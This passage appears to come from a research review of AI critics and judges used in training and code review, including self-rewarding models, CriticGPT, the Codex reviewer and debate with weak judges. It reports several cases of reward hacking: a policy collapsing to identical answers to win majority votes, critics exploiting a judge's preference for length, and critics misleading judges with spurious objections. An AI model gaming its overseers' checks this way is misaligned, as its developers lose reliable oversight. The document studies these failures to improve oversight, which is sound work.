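ICRL offers little evidence on whether a model can judge its own answers, because the environment identifies the failures before the critic reviews them. If the model treats a false theorem as true, its wrong result still won't match the answer key. K2's critic has no such external check on subjective prompts.

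### When the writer's errors are the judge's blind spots

In an invented example, a writer answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, 100 because it learned something false and 100 through slips. A judge that learned the same falsehoods accepts the first 100 errors and catches 80% of the slips, so it finds 80 errors. A separate judge has also learned falsehoods about a tenth of the questions, but they are unrelated to the writer's errors. It misses about 20 errors on those questions and catches 80% of the other 180, so it finds about 144. Training the writer on the first judge's verdicts would discourage slips and reinforce the falsehoods.

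Real models fall somewhere between these cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared many models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance with three wrong options. A judge from another company is therefore less independent than it looks, though it should still share fewer of the writer's errors than the writer would when judging its own work.

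A model sometimes misses errors in its own writing that it knows enough to correct. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui placed identical errors in a model's own unfinished answer and in a user's message. The 14 models tested, none of them trained for long reasoning, often corrected the user's error but continued past their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this difference. A shared model may therefore catch more of its errors when it reads the finished answer under a separate prompt, as ICRL's critic does. A new prompt cannot help when the error comes from a false belief, because the model holds that belief both as writer and as judge.

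### What happened in self-rewarding training

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a model as its own judge. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and on model-generated examples of judging, keeping only the judging examples that agreed with human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each answer out of five, and the researchers used DPO to train it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest.

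After two such rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its judgement also improved. On held-out pairs of answers, its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%, although the two rounds included no new examples of judging. This is the most direct support for the argument that a shared model's judgement improves as its writing does.

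In the same experiment, the average answer more than doubled in length over the two rounds. Longer answers can be better, but GPT-4, which judged the benchmark, also tends to favour them, so we can't tell from the win rate alone how much of the gain was real. The judge's improvement was measured on a fixed set of ranked pairs written by people, but in training it had to score the model's own, increasingly polished answers. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers miss more errors by stronger writers, so a judge can improve on a fixed test and still miss more of the writer's errors as the writer improves.

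This kind of failure is easier to see with mathematics problems, because researchers can withhold the answer key from training and use it only to measure accuracy. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* Their model answered each problem many times and earned a reward for every answer that matched the majority. The reward depends on a vote instead of a written judgement, but the standard still comes from the policy and changes with it.

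At first, accuracy rose about as much as it did in training with the answer key, but it collapsed with longer training. The model had learned to give the same final answer to every problem, which made the vote unanimous and maximized the reward. K2's pairwise ranking does not reward agreement itself, so it would not fail in exactly this way, but its subjective rewards also lack an outside check on each answer.

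### Remedies, and what they leave unsolved

Shafayat and colleagues prevented the collapse by taking the majority answers from a fixed earlier version of the model, so the policy could no longer raise its reward by changing the labels. Freezing the judge clearly helped here, though it also kept the earlier version's mistakes. Stopping early and training on easier problems, where the majority is more often right, also helped.

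Even when the judge works well, the policy's best and worst answers become more alike as it improves, so each pair gives DPO a weaker training signal. To keep the answers in each pair different, *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) takes the rejected answers from the starting model and uses a newer version of the model to help choose the preferred ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, this gave a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding training. The method doesn't correct a judge that prefers the wrong answer.

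An external check can do that on the tasks it covers. *AudioRSI* uses one to decide whether the current policy may take over as critic. That check measures how well the model answers, so a model that had become a better solver but a more lenient judge would still pass. K2 uses an external check to train the critic's judging itself, but only on checkable tasks.

In ICRL, the solver and critic improved together during training, which makes their gains hard to separate. On ALFWorld, the solver's success rate rose from about 40% to over 90%, and the critic's average reward rose from about 26% to 60%. As with ECHO, part of the critic's gain may come from the stronger solver. Pairing saved solvers with saved critics in a grid, as in *CAFE*, would separate the two effects.

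## OpenAI's critics, from summaries to code review

Pairing every writer with every critic can also show whether critics keep up as models become more capable. OpenAI researchers did this in 2022, using models of different sizes instead of saved versions from one training run. In 2024 the company presented CriticGPT, a critic that finds bugs in ChatGPT's code. Since 2025 its coding agent Codex has reviewed pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. All these critics write comments for people, who decide whether each one is right.

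### Better critics, but harder summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom is in a video game. Each model learned both tasks from human examples, so any knowledge it can use to write a summary should also be available when it criticises one.

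Across five models, the more capable ones wrote summaries with fewer visible flaws. Labelers found nothing to criticise in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with under 15% for the weakest. When their own summaries did have a flaw, the more capable models were also more likely to write a critique that people found helpful.

Saunders and colleagues then had critics of each size review summaries by writers of each size. Larger critics gave more helpful critiques, but larger writers were harder to criticise, even among summaries in which labelers had found a flaw. Critiques became more helpful when the critic and writer grew together, but less helpful when only the writer grew, a situation similar to a frozen critic judging an improving policy.

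The result may not hold when a writer is trained to satisfy a critic. The models learned only from human examples, and Saunders and colleagues did not know whether the trend would survive reinforcement learning of both writer and critic. The trend was also less consistent on four artificial tasks, including addition and logic puzzles.

The human labels behind these results were incomplete too. Labelers found a flaw in 54% of model-written summaries on their own and in 78% when they saw eight model-written critiques of each summary. Unassisted labelers had therefore missed flaws in some summaries, though some of the extra complaints were minor. In summaries that people had written to mislead, labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it.

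### Can a model state the faults it detects?

A critic may detect that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. To test for this, Saunders and colleagues measured three abilities on one scale:

- Generation is the quality of a single answer.
- Discrimination is the quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by the model's own estimate of whether each has a flaw.
- Critique is the quality of the better of two answers when the model criticises both and a person picks the one with the less serious valid criticism.

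One way to score a choice between two answers is to compare the chosen answer with the first one, counting a draw as half a win. A random choice scores 50%. A perfect choice scores 75%, because the first answer is already the better one in half the cases, which gives a draw, and the choice wins in the other half (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75). If a model scored 65% by discrimination and only 60% by critique, it would be detecting something that its critiques did not convey.

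On summaries, discrimination beat critique by about the same margin at every model size. Discrimination also did better on logic puzzles, but critique did better on addition and reading comprehension. For example, when the answer given for 505,579 + 900,050 was 1,505,629, the critique was that the sixth digit from the right should be 4, which a person can check in seconds. Such checks help critique somewhat, because a model can suggest a possible fault and leave the person to reject it if it's wrong.

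Saunders and colleagues conclude that larger models may still have relevant knowledge that they do not put into critiques. Another possible explanation they give is that a discriminator can use clues that are not faults, such as a writing style common in flawed answers. In that case, the model has no unstated criticism.

Later evidence from code shows that a discriminator's score is a poor upper limit on what a critic can find. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained discriminators to tell whether someone had planted a bug in a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

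### CriticGPT: planted bugs and natural bugs

McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT from a GPT-4 model. Most of its training data came from contractors who edited ChatGPT's code to add subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had found it in review. The same contractors ranked several critiques of the edited code. The researchers then trained the critic with PPO, using a reward model fitted to these rankings.

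Planting bugs gave the contractors known errors to judge critiques against, and they agreed with one another more often about which critique was better when they knew of a specific bug. They also had to check that an existing critic missed the new bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this. OpenAI updated that critic twice during data collection, so the bugs partly followed its remaining weaknesses. But people wrote the bugs, and a policy's mistakes may be different.

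The researchers therefore also tested CriticGPT on natural bugs, which are errors by ChatGPT that an earlier labeler had caught. Contractors preferred its critiques to ChatGPT's in 62.7% of comparisons and to human critiques in 62.8%. Both figures round to 63%, which is why OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives that number for the comparison with ChatGPT and the paper's summary gives it for the comparison with people.

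On planted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The lead was smaller on natural bugs, perhaps because CriticGPT's skill only partly transferred to them. The choice of test cases could also explain the difference, since a person had already found every natural bug in the set.

McAleese and colleagues found more direct evidence that the training narrowed what the critic looked for. The critic learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Without the search method described below, its critiques of natural bugs could be less complete than ChatGPT's, although they contained fewer false claims. If the training examples do not resemble the policy's own mistakes, fine-tuning can thus make a critic miss errors it would otherwise have reported.

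### Finding more bugs or raising fewer false alarms

Recall is the share of real bugs that a critic finds, and precision is the share of its comments that are right. A critic that makes more comments usually finds more bugs but also raises more false alarms.

One of CriticGPT's critiques found a real security hole but also exaggerated other problems. ChatGPT had written a function that should open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that files in another folder whose name starts with "/safedir" would also pass the check. It also objected that the function opens files only for reading, and it overstated the seriousness of this and other points.

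McAleese and colleagues controlled the balance with a search that generated 28 critiques of each answer and kept the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages criticised

In an invented example, a critique of two passages scores 1.0 and a critique of five passages scores 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the shorter critique ranks higher. Raising the bonus to 0.3 makes the totals 1.6 and 1.9, and the longer critique ranks higher. Developers can therefore adjust the preference for longer critiques without retraining the critic.

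Human reviewers further improved the balance between completeness and false claims. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone, and they removed many of its false claims. Their critiques still contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints than those written without CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training labels, because testing each setting would have required its own round of data collection and policy training.

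For the same reason, the study does not show whether CriticGPT improves a policy. The researchers did not train one policy on labels from assisted contractors and another on labels from unassisted ones. They also did not test a fixed CriticGPT on successive policies, so the 63% figure does not show how long such a critic stays reliable.

One unsuccessful experiment suggests how a critic can fall behind. McAleese and colleagues collected pairs of solutions to difficult contest problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and asked contractors to pick the one that passed. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized model did not help the contractors significantly. The researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to get correct solutions to such hard problems, but the critic had only one attempt at each solution. They suspect this difference in computation is why the critiques did not help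 more.

### The Codex reviewer: the whole repository and running code

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code and could not open other files. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the Codex reviewer, which can search the whole repository and run the code. OpenAI trained the reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Suppose a pull request changes a function to return nothing, instead of an empty list, when a search finds no results. Code in another file loops over the result and will now crash, though the changed lines look harmless. A reviewer that sees only those lines has to guess whether such code exists, while one with access to the whole repository can find it and run the program to confirm the crash.

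Trębacz and colleagues report that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it had repository access and could run code. A critic can therefore improve with more information, even if its weights stay the same. Training GPT-5 specifically for review improved the results further. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) describes the evaluation, in which experienced engineers rated comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Comments by GPT-5-Codex were less likely to be wrong or unimportant.

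### A different critic for training

Trębacz and colleagues argue that the critic used in training and the reviewer given to developers should differ. They say a useful comment should have a high value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose fixing a bug early saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. The expected value of a comment is then 80P − 30 minutes, where P is the chance that the comment is correct, so the reviewer should comment when P is above 37.5%. If fixing a minor problem early saves only 15 minutes, the expected value is 35P − 30, and P has to be above about 86%.

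In training, nobody has to read the critic's comments, so checking them takes almost no effort. Trębacz and colleagues consider it acceptable for a training critic to be oversensitive if it catches more mistakes. A training critic can also use extra information about the task, while the deployed reviewer often has to infer what the developer intended. MiniMax likewise accepted more false rejections from its proof verifiers to avoid false approvals.

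False alarms still do harm in training, because a critic that often rejects unfamiliar but correct code teaches the policy to avoid such code. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a policy that optimises too hard for its critic may become overly cautious or write in an artificial style, which would make its code harder to review later. They therefore treat review for developers as a separate training task.

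This separation may reduce exploitation of the shipped reviewer, since the policy is trained less directly to satisfy it. The protection is incomplete because the writer and reviewer are the same underlying model and may share errors.

### Comments on Codex's own code

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex in the cloud. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests and 52.7% of all comments.

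The overall figure is probably a poor measure of the reviewer's usefulness on model-written code. If the three rates cover the same comments and there are only these two groups, about 4% of the comments concern Codex's pull requests, because that is the share at which 46% and 53% average to 52.7%. Allowing for rounding, the share could be as high as 12%. A large drop in the reviewer's usefulness on Codex's code would then barely change the overall figure.

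A code change is also an imperfect sign that a comment was right. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said she had thought some comments on her own code were wrong, and found only after an hour of checking that they were correct. A busy author would have ignored them. Other authors may accept a wrong comment, especially since Codex often helps to make the change. Authors who did not write the code themselves may be more likely to make either mistake.

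Even if authors judged every comment correctly, the rate would measure precision and not recall. In this invented example, they fix every real bug that the reviewer reports and ignore every false alarm:

| Per 1,000 pull requests | Earlier policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Serious bugs | 200 | 200 |
| Bugs found | 120 | 60 |
| False alarms | 120 | 60 |
| Comments followed by a change | 50% | 50% |
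| Bugs missed | 80 | 140 |

The reviewer now finds half as many bugs and makes half as many comments, but authors act on the same share of its comments as before. The drop in comments might be a warning, but it could also happen if the policy wrote fewer bugs and triggered fewer false alarms.

The difference between 46% and 53% is therefore hard to interpret. The reviewer may be worse at judging Codex's code, or Codex's pull requests may just contain fewer serious bugs, which would lower precision by itself.

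### Recall with a smaller budget

To measure recall, Trębacz and colleagues collected issues that an earlier review model had found in OpenAI's code and that people had confirmed were real. They then ran a newer reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, with different reasoning budgets and counted how many of these issues it found.

The reviewer found a large share of the serious issues using a small fraction of the tokens the writer used. This supports the idea of a generation-verification gap. Writing a correct change can require a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong may take only one good guess and a test. Extra budget mostly improved calibration and reduced false alarms.

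The reviewer found fewer of the known issues in Codex's code than in human-written code, and its recall on Codex's code also fell faster as the budget shrank. This may be because the bugs Codex leaves behind take more searching to find, in which case a larger budget would help. It would help much less if the reviewer missed a bug because it made the same mistake as Codex about how a library works.

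This test cannot distinguish well between the two explanations, because the known issues are ones a related model had already found. Suppose 100 pull requests contain 100 bugs and the earlier reviewer found 60. If the new reviewer finds 54 of those 60 and 10 of the other 40, its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall is 64%. Bugs that both reviewers miss do not appear in the test. If such bugs are more common in Codex's code, the true difference between model-written and human-written code is larger than the measured one.

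Whether a reviewer's budget is large enough also depends on how the code was produced. If a developer generates 50 versions of a change and keeps the one that passes the tests, that version may contain only bugs that the tests cannot detect. A reviewer with one short attempt may then be at a disadvantage, as in the contest-code experiment.

### Is oversight being weakened?

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot cleanly and directly measure whether the model learns to avoid its own checks. They instead compare how often the reviewer raises useful issues in Codex's code and in human-written code. They write that because the reviewer remains similarly effective on both, oversight does not appear to be "meaningfully weakened".

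Their figures show that in late 2025 the reviewer still found many problems in Codex's code that developers chose to fix, so it was still useful on its own model's work. But both measures were worse for Codex's code. Each measure also compares two kinds of author instead of following one reviewer over time, so the figures don't show whether the difference was shrinking, stable or growing with each new version of Codex.

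Trębacz and colleagues also saw fewer cases in which merged code later needed a bug fix, though they give no figures. This evidence depends less on the reviewer's comments, and such fixes can reveal bugs that the reviewer missed. However, Codex's own coding may have improved over the same period, and some bugs take months to appear.

A stronger test would freeze the GPT-5-Codex reviewer and compare it with the GPT-5.1 version on code from both models. To measure recall, engineers would have to check pull requests with and without review comments. If the frozen reviewer lost recall on the newer code and the updated one did not, updating would have helped. If both lost recall, the reviewers would be falling behind the writer even though OpenAI trains them together.

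Such an audit depends on people still examining the code themselves. Trębacz has already seen developers begin to treat a clean Codex review as enough, although OpenAI advises using Codex alongside human reviewers. If people stop looking for bugs that Codex missed, fewer of those bugs will become known issues. Codex's measured recall could then stay high while more bugs go unnoticed.

### Newer figures from 2026

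In a 2026 post about review instructions, OpenAI reports that its weekly pull requests have more than doubled since the fourth quarter of 2025, and that review can quickly become the bottleneck. When each human reviewer has more code to review, it is harder to check what the automated reviewer misses.

AGENTS.md is a text file in which developers write instructions for coding agents. According to AgentPedia (2026), OpenAI added support for custom review rules in this file on 20 July. A team might, for instance, require an identifier on every payment request to prevent double charging. *Custom Code Review Rules in AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that the reviewer caught 58% of violations of project-specific rules without written guidance and 98% with it.

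OpenAI ran this evaluation itself, and it covers rules that someone had already written down. Still, the improvement came from changing what the reviewer reads, not its weights, so most of the missed violations were due to missing information. When a project changes its rules, a frozen critic may need only an updated file, but the file will not help it catch a bug that no one has thought to describe.

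Progress on ordinary bugs may be slower. Qodo, which makes code review tools, found that GPT-5.6 catches about the same share of real issues as GPT-5.5 on its benchmark, with fewer false alarms and about half the tokens. Qodo has a commercial interest in the result. The comparison also does not show whether code written by GPT-5.6 is harder to review. If it is, the share of issues caught could fall in practice even if it stays level on the benchmark.

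Comparing Codex's code with human-written code will also become less informative. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a team that writes no code by hand. If more teams work this way, the remaining human-written pull requests may come from unusual projects or involve unusually difficult changes. A difference in how often authors act on comments could then reflect the kind of work rather than who wrote the code.

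## Critics and judges weaker than the model they assess

OpenAI's code reviewer improves along with its code writer, but a frozen critic may eventually become weaker than a policy that keeps learning. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 start with a critic or judge that is already weaker than the model it assesses. In most of them, a judge or verifier gives a verdict on an answer, while a critic writes an objection or a suggestion.

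### A fixed verifier and stronger writers

The most direct test is to keep the verifier fixed and change the writer, which Zhou and colleagues did on about 4,400 problems. Qwen2.5-72B, as the verifier, detected 68% of wrong answers when the writer was Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% when it was Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B is smaller than the verifier but better at mathematics. On one group of hard problems, it solved about 60% and the verifier solved about 40%. Even if the verifier accepted every correct answer by Qwen3-32B, its Youden's index would be only 0.17.

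To separate the writer's strength from the difficulty of the problems, the researchers measured error detection only on problems that every writer had got wrong at least once. They also graded problems by how often the models solved them. Strength and difficulty affected different abilities:

| Change | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problems | More | No consistent trend |
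| Stronger writer | Slightly more | Far fewer |

Verifiers reject correct answers to hard problems partly because they tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results. In 39% of the cases where GPT-4o rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, its own solution contained a mistake. Weak writers' errors are easier to catch because more of their wrong answers contradict themselves, contain arithmetic slips, or stop before reaching a result. A strong writer is more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there.

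A verifier that solves the question itself and compares answers can do worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier settles on a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer and accepts any wrong answer that matches its own. If the writer picks the two wrong options equally often, the verifier accepts half of the wrong answers, so Youden's index is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. In Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO, training on such verdicts makes the policy worse. Zhou and colleagues found below-chance accuracy on hard reasoning questions, some of which had only three options.

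A stronger verifier does not always solve the problem. When the writer was strong, GPT-4o helped little more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because both missed more errors. Discarding the answers that either verifier rejected raised a strong writer's accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points. Two verifiers that reason at length before deciding also caught fewer errors by stronger writers.

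### A weak critic that only suggests a direction

A model that cannot tell whether an answer is right may still give a useful hint, such as a reminder to check a boundary case. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, first tested this without any training. A strong model answered a question, a weak model commented, and the strong model revised its answer. They repeated this 16 times per question with Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) as the strong model and Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) as the critic. The table shows how often at least one of the 16 final answers was correct:

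| Comment given to the strong model | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None, first answers only | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| A new comment on each answer | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| One comment that had led to a repair, reused | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| One random comment, reused | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| One comment that had spoiled a correct answer, reused | 83.3% | 88.0% |

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. In the third and fifth rows, the researchers picked a comment of the stated kind where one existed. On GPQA-Diamond, whether a comment helped depended on its quality. On IFEval, scores rose by 10 points even with the worst comments, so much of the benefit may come from having a second attempt. Having the model revise its answer without any comment would have shown how much.

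### Filtering and distilling the comments

The training method, on-policy critique distillation (OPCD), teaches the strong model to answer as if it had read a good comment. Each epoch, or pass through the training questions, works as follows:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question.
2. The weak critic comments on each answer without seeing the answer key.
3. The strong model revises each answer using the comment.
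4. A filter keeps the comment only if the revised answer is correct and the comment is relevant and useful as guidance.
5. The strong model trains on the comments that pass, together with those kept from earlier epochs.

The second check serves the same purpose as TAIScore, since a correct revision doesn't show that the comment helped.

In the last step, a frozen copy of the strong model acts as the teacher. It reads the question and the comment, while the student, the same model in training, reads only the question. Both predict each next token of the original answer, so the revised answer serves only to filter the comments. Training reduces the KL divergence between the two predictions, summed over the answer:

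Σ p(v) × log(p(v)/q(v))

Here p(v) is the student's probability for token v, and q(v) is the teacher's. In an invented example, a physics answer is about to state how a force changes. The student gives "doubles" a probability of 0.8 and "halves" 0.2. The teacher's context includes a comment suggesting another look at the denominator, and it gives "doubles" 0.3 and "halves" 0.7. The divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.7) = 0.53, and training lowers it by moving the student towards "halves". Where the comment doesn't change the probabilities, the divergence is zero. OPCD therefore learns most from tokens whose probabilities the comment changed, whereas ICRL gives less weight to a token that the comment made more likely.

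Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 129 science questions with comments by Qwen3-1.7B and tested it on 121 others, with eight attempts at each:

| Epoch | Average accuracy | At least one of eight correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.2% | 70.2% |
| 1 | 39.9% | 70.2% |
| 2 | 41.1% | 72.7% |
| 3 | 40.5% | 66.1% |
| 4 | 39.1% | 69.4% |
| 5 | 41.3% | 70.2% |
| 6 | 42.7% | 73.6% |
| 7 | 40.8% | 71.1% |
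| 8 | 40.0% | 70.2% |
| 9 | 40.2% | 70.2% |
| 10 | 39.3% | 76.9% |

The paper describes this as improvement over epochs, but average accuracy peaked at epoch 6 and ended one point above where it started. The peak is also the best of ten tests on a small set, where each question counts for 0.8 points. The result was clearer for instruction following, where Phi-4's average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.1% in eight training steps, dipped to 64.8% and ended the second epoch at 68.7%.

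The critic's weights stayed fixed during policy training, so OPCD also tests a frozen critic. The later decline on science questions might mean that the critic's advice had become less useful to the improved policy, but overfitting could also explain it, since there were only 129 training questions.

In OPCD, the critic doesn't have to judge answers, but the method still depends on knowing which revisions are correct. Jin and colleagues motivate it with tasks that may lack reliable labels, yet their training runs used the correctness check. Suppose 100 comments sound relevant, but only 60 lead to correct revisions. Without an answer key, the filter keeps all 100 instead of just those 60, and 40% of the training examples may teach the policy to follow misleading advice.

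A judge model could replace the answer key, as in the TAIScore experiments on writing, but that judge was 15 times the size of the critic. A majority vote among the revisions could also replace it, but when Shafayat and colleagues trained a policy on its own majority votes, the policy learned to give the same answer to every question.

### A stronger critic and a weaker judge

In debate, by contrast, the critic is as strong as the policy, and a weaker judge uses its objections to reach a verdict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, solved the problem. Another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and argued for its view. The weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct.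 In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defended its solution and there was no critic.

The researchers measured the judge by macro-F1. For each class of answer, correct and incorrect, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. A judge that accepts everything gets only 0.41 when 70% of the answers are correct. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict:

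| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Solved by each alone | Gain from debate | Judge checked: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
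| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

In the first three pairings, debate cut the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points and hardly changed its rejection rate for correct ones. The first gain came partly from the instructions. With a simpler prompt for the judge, it shrank to 7.3 points, mainly because consultancy improved.

The critic's advantage over the judge predicted where debate would help. In the three successful pairings, the critic classified solutions more accurately than the judge did alone, and the judge's macro-F1 in debate came within three points of the critic's. In the other two pairings, the critic had almost no advantage. The generation-verification gap was not predictive, because all five critics were better at checking solutions than at producing them.

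Suppose the judge and the critic are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. They are both right in 64% of cases, both wrong in 4%, and disagree in 32%. If the critic gives only a verdict, the judge can do no better than guess when they disagree, so it is right in 64% + 16% = 80% of cases, the same as without the critic. If the critic is right 90% of the time, the judge can reach 90% by following it. To gain from a critic of equal accuracy, the judge needs reasons that show which of them is right.

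*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same experiments, describes such a reason. A program had to construct a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the program rejected only values of s below n. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample cases and accepted the program. The critic supplied the bound and a failing case, n = 3 and s = 3, where the smallest possible sum is 5. The judge then rederived the bound, traced the case and rejected the program.

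In a debate with gpt-oss-20B as judge, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed for n = 0. The judge dismissed the objection without checking it against the code. Its table of checks listed a special case for n = 0 that the code did not contain.

Five pairings are too few to tell which condition matters more. The two judges that did less checking also had critics with no advantage, and the three successful pairings were the most capable ones. Giving gpt-oss-20B a much stronger critic would help separate the two explanations.

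### Why the first message was enough

Elasky and colleagues also removed all the later speeches, so the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first message. In the successful pairings, 94% to 99% of the verdicts matched those from full debates. Once the judge has traced a failing input through the program, a speech defending the program cannot change the output. If the judge doesn't trace the input, another speech gives it more text to summarise but no better evidence.

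This finding is about judging finished answers. A rebuttal might matter more during training, because the critic can learn to invent convincing objections and the proposer needs a way to answer them.

### Choosing answers that win debates

An accurate judge is meant to help produce an accurate policy, but either can be accurate without the other. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this with best-of-n selection, a substitute for training that takes less compute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker model, scored every debate by the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (proofs in Lean).

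Best-of-n draws n solutions at random from the pool and keeps the one with the highest score. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom among 50, the chance of selecting it is

(r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ

With n = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance, compared with 2% for a randomly chosen one. The researchers applied the same procedure to the critic, keeping the critique that lowered the judge's score most.

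Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy on the puzzles by 20 points. On LiveCodeBench, the selected solutions won more often but were correct less often. Adding one ordinary critique removed this effect, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the Lean proofs, a critique helped but a rebuttal lowered accuracy. Giving the proposer more tokens instead of using debate worked less well on LiveCodeBench and the puzzles, but better on Lean.

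Choosing the strongest of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one barely changed overall accuracy, which suggests that a frozen critic may be enough under mild selection pressure. But 28 questions are too few to rule out a small effect, and best-of-n selection cannot produce the exploits that a policy learns over many updates. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest one added little except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals.

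Arcadia Alignment reports the proposer's accuracy because even a poor judge can improve a policy if its verdicts are informative on average. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, and training reproduces the mix of accepted answers. Each round then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. A policy that starts at 50% accuracy reaches 60% after one round, 69% after two and 77% after three, although the judge's error rates never change. A judge that makes few errors can still ruin a policy that learns to produce a kind of wrong answer the judge accepts. High accuracy on a fixed set of answers would not reveal this problem.

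### Training against a frozen weak judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used reinforcement learning instead of best-of-n in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge solved 67% of the validation problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

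The same policy also played the critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution, the solver earned the share of votes in its favour, and the critic earned the rest. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results. They tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. This correlation is 1 when the verdicts are perfect and 0 when they are uninformative.

Without a critic, this correlation fell steadily. The policy's reward kept rising, while its accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak:

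| Training signal | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Frozen judge alone | 72.6% |
| Frozen judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 45% of the difference between the judge and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two-point higher peak, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. But slower training may explain part of the stability. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the policy had probably changed less after the same number of steps. Comparing the runs at equal KL divergence from the starting policy, as Gao and colleagues did, would show how much the critic contributed.

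The critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also cut short some explanations that might have helped the judge. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to end in such exploitation unless developers restrict the players. They cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which the policy's accuracy rose but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

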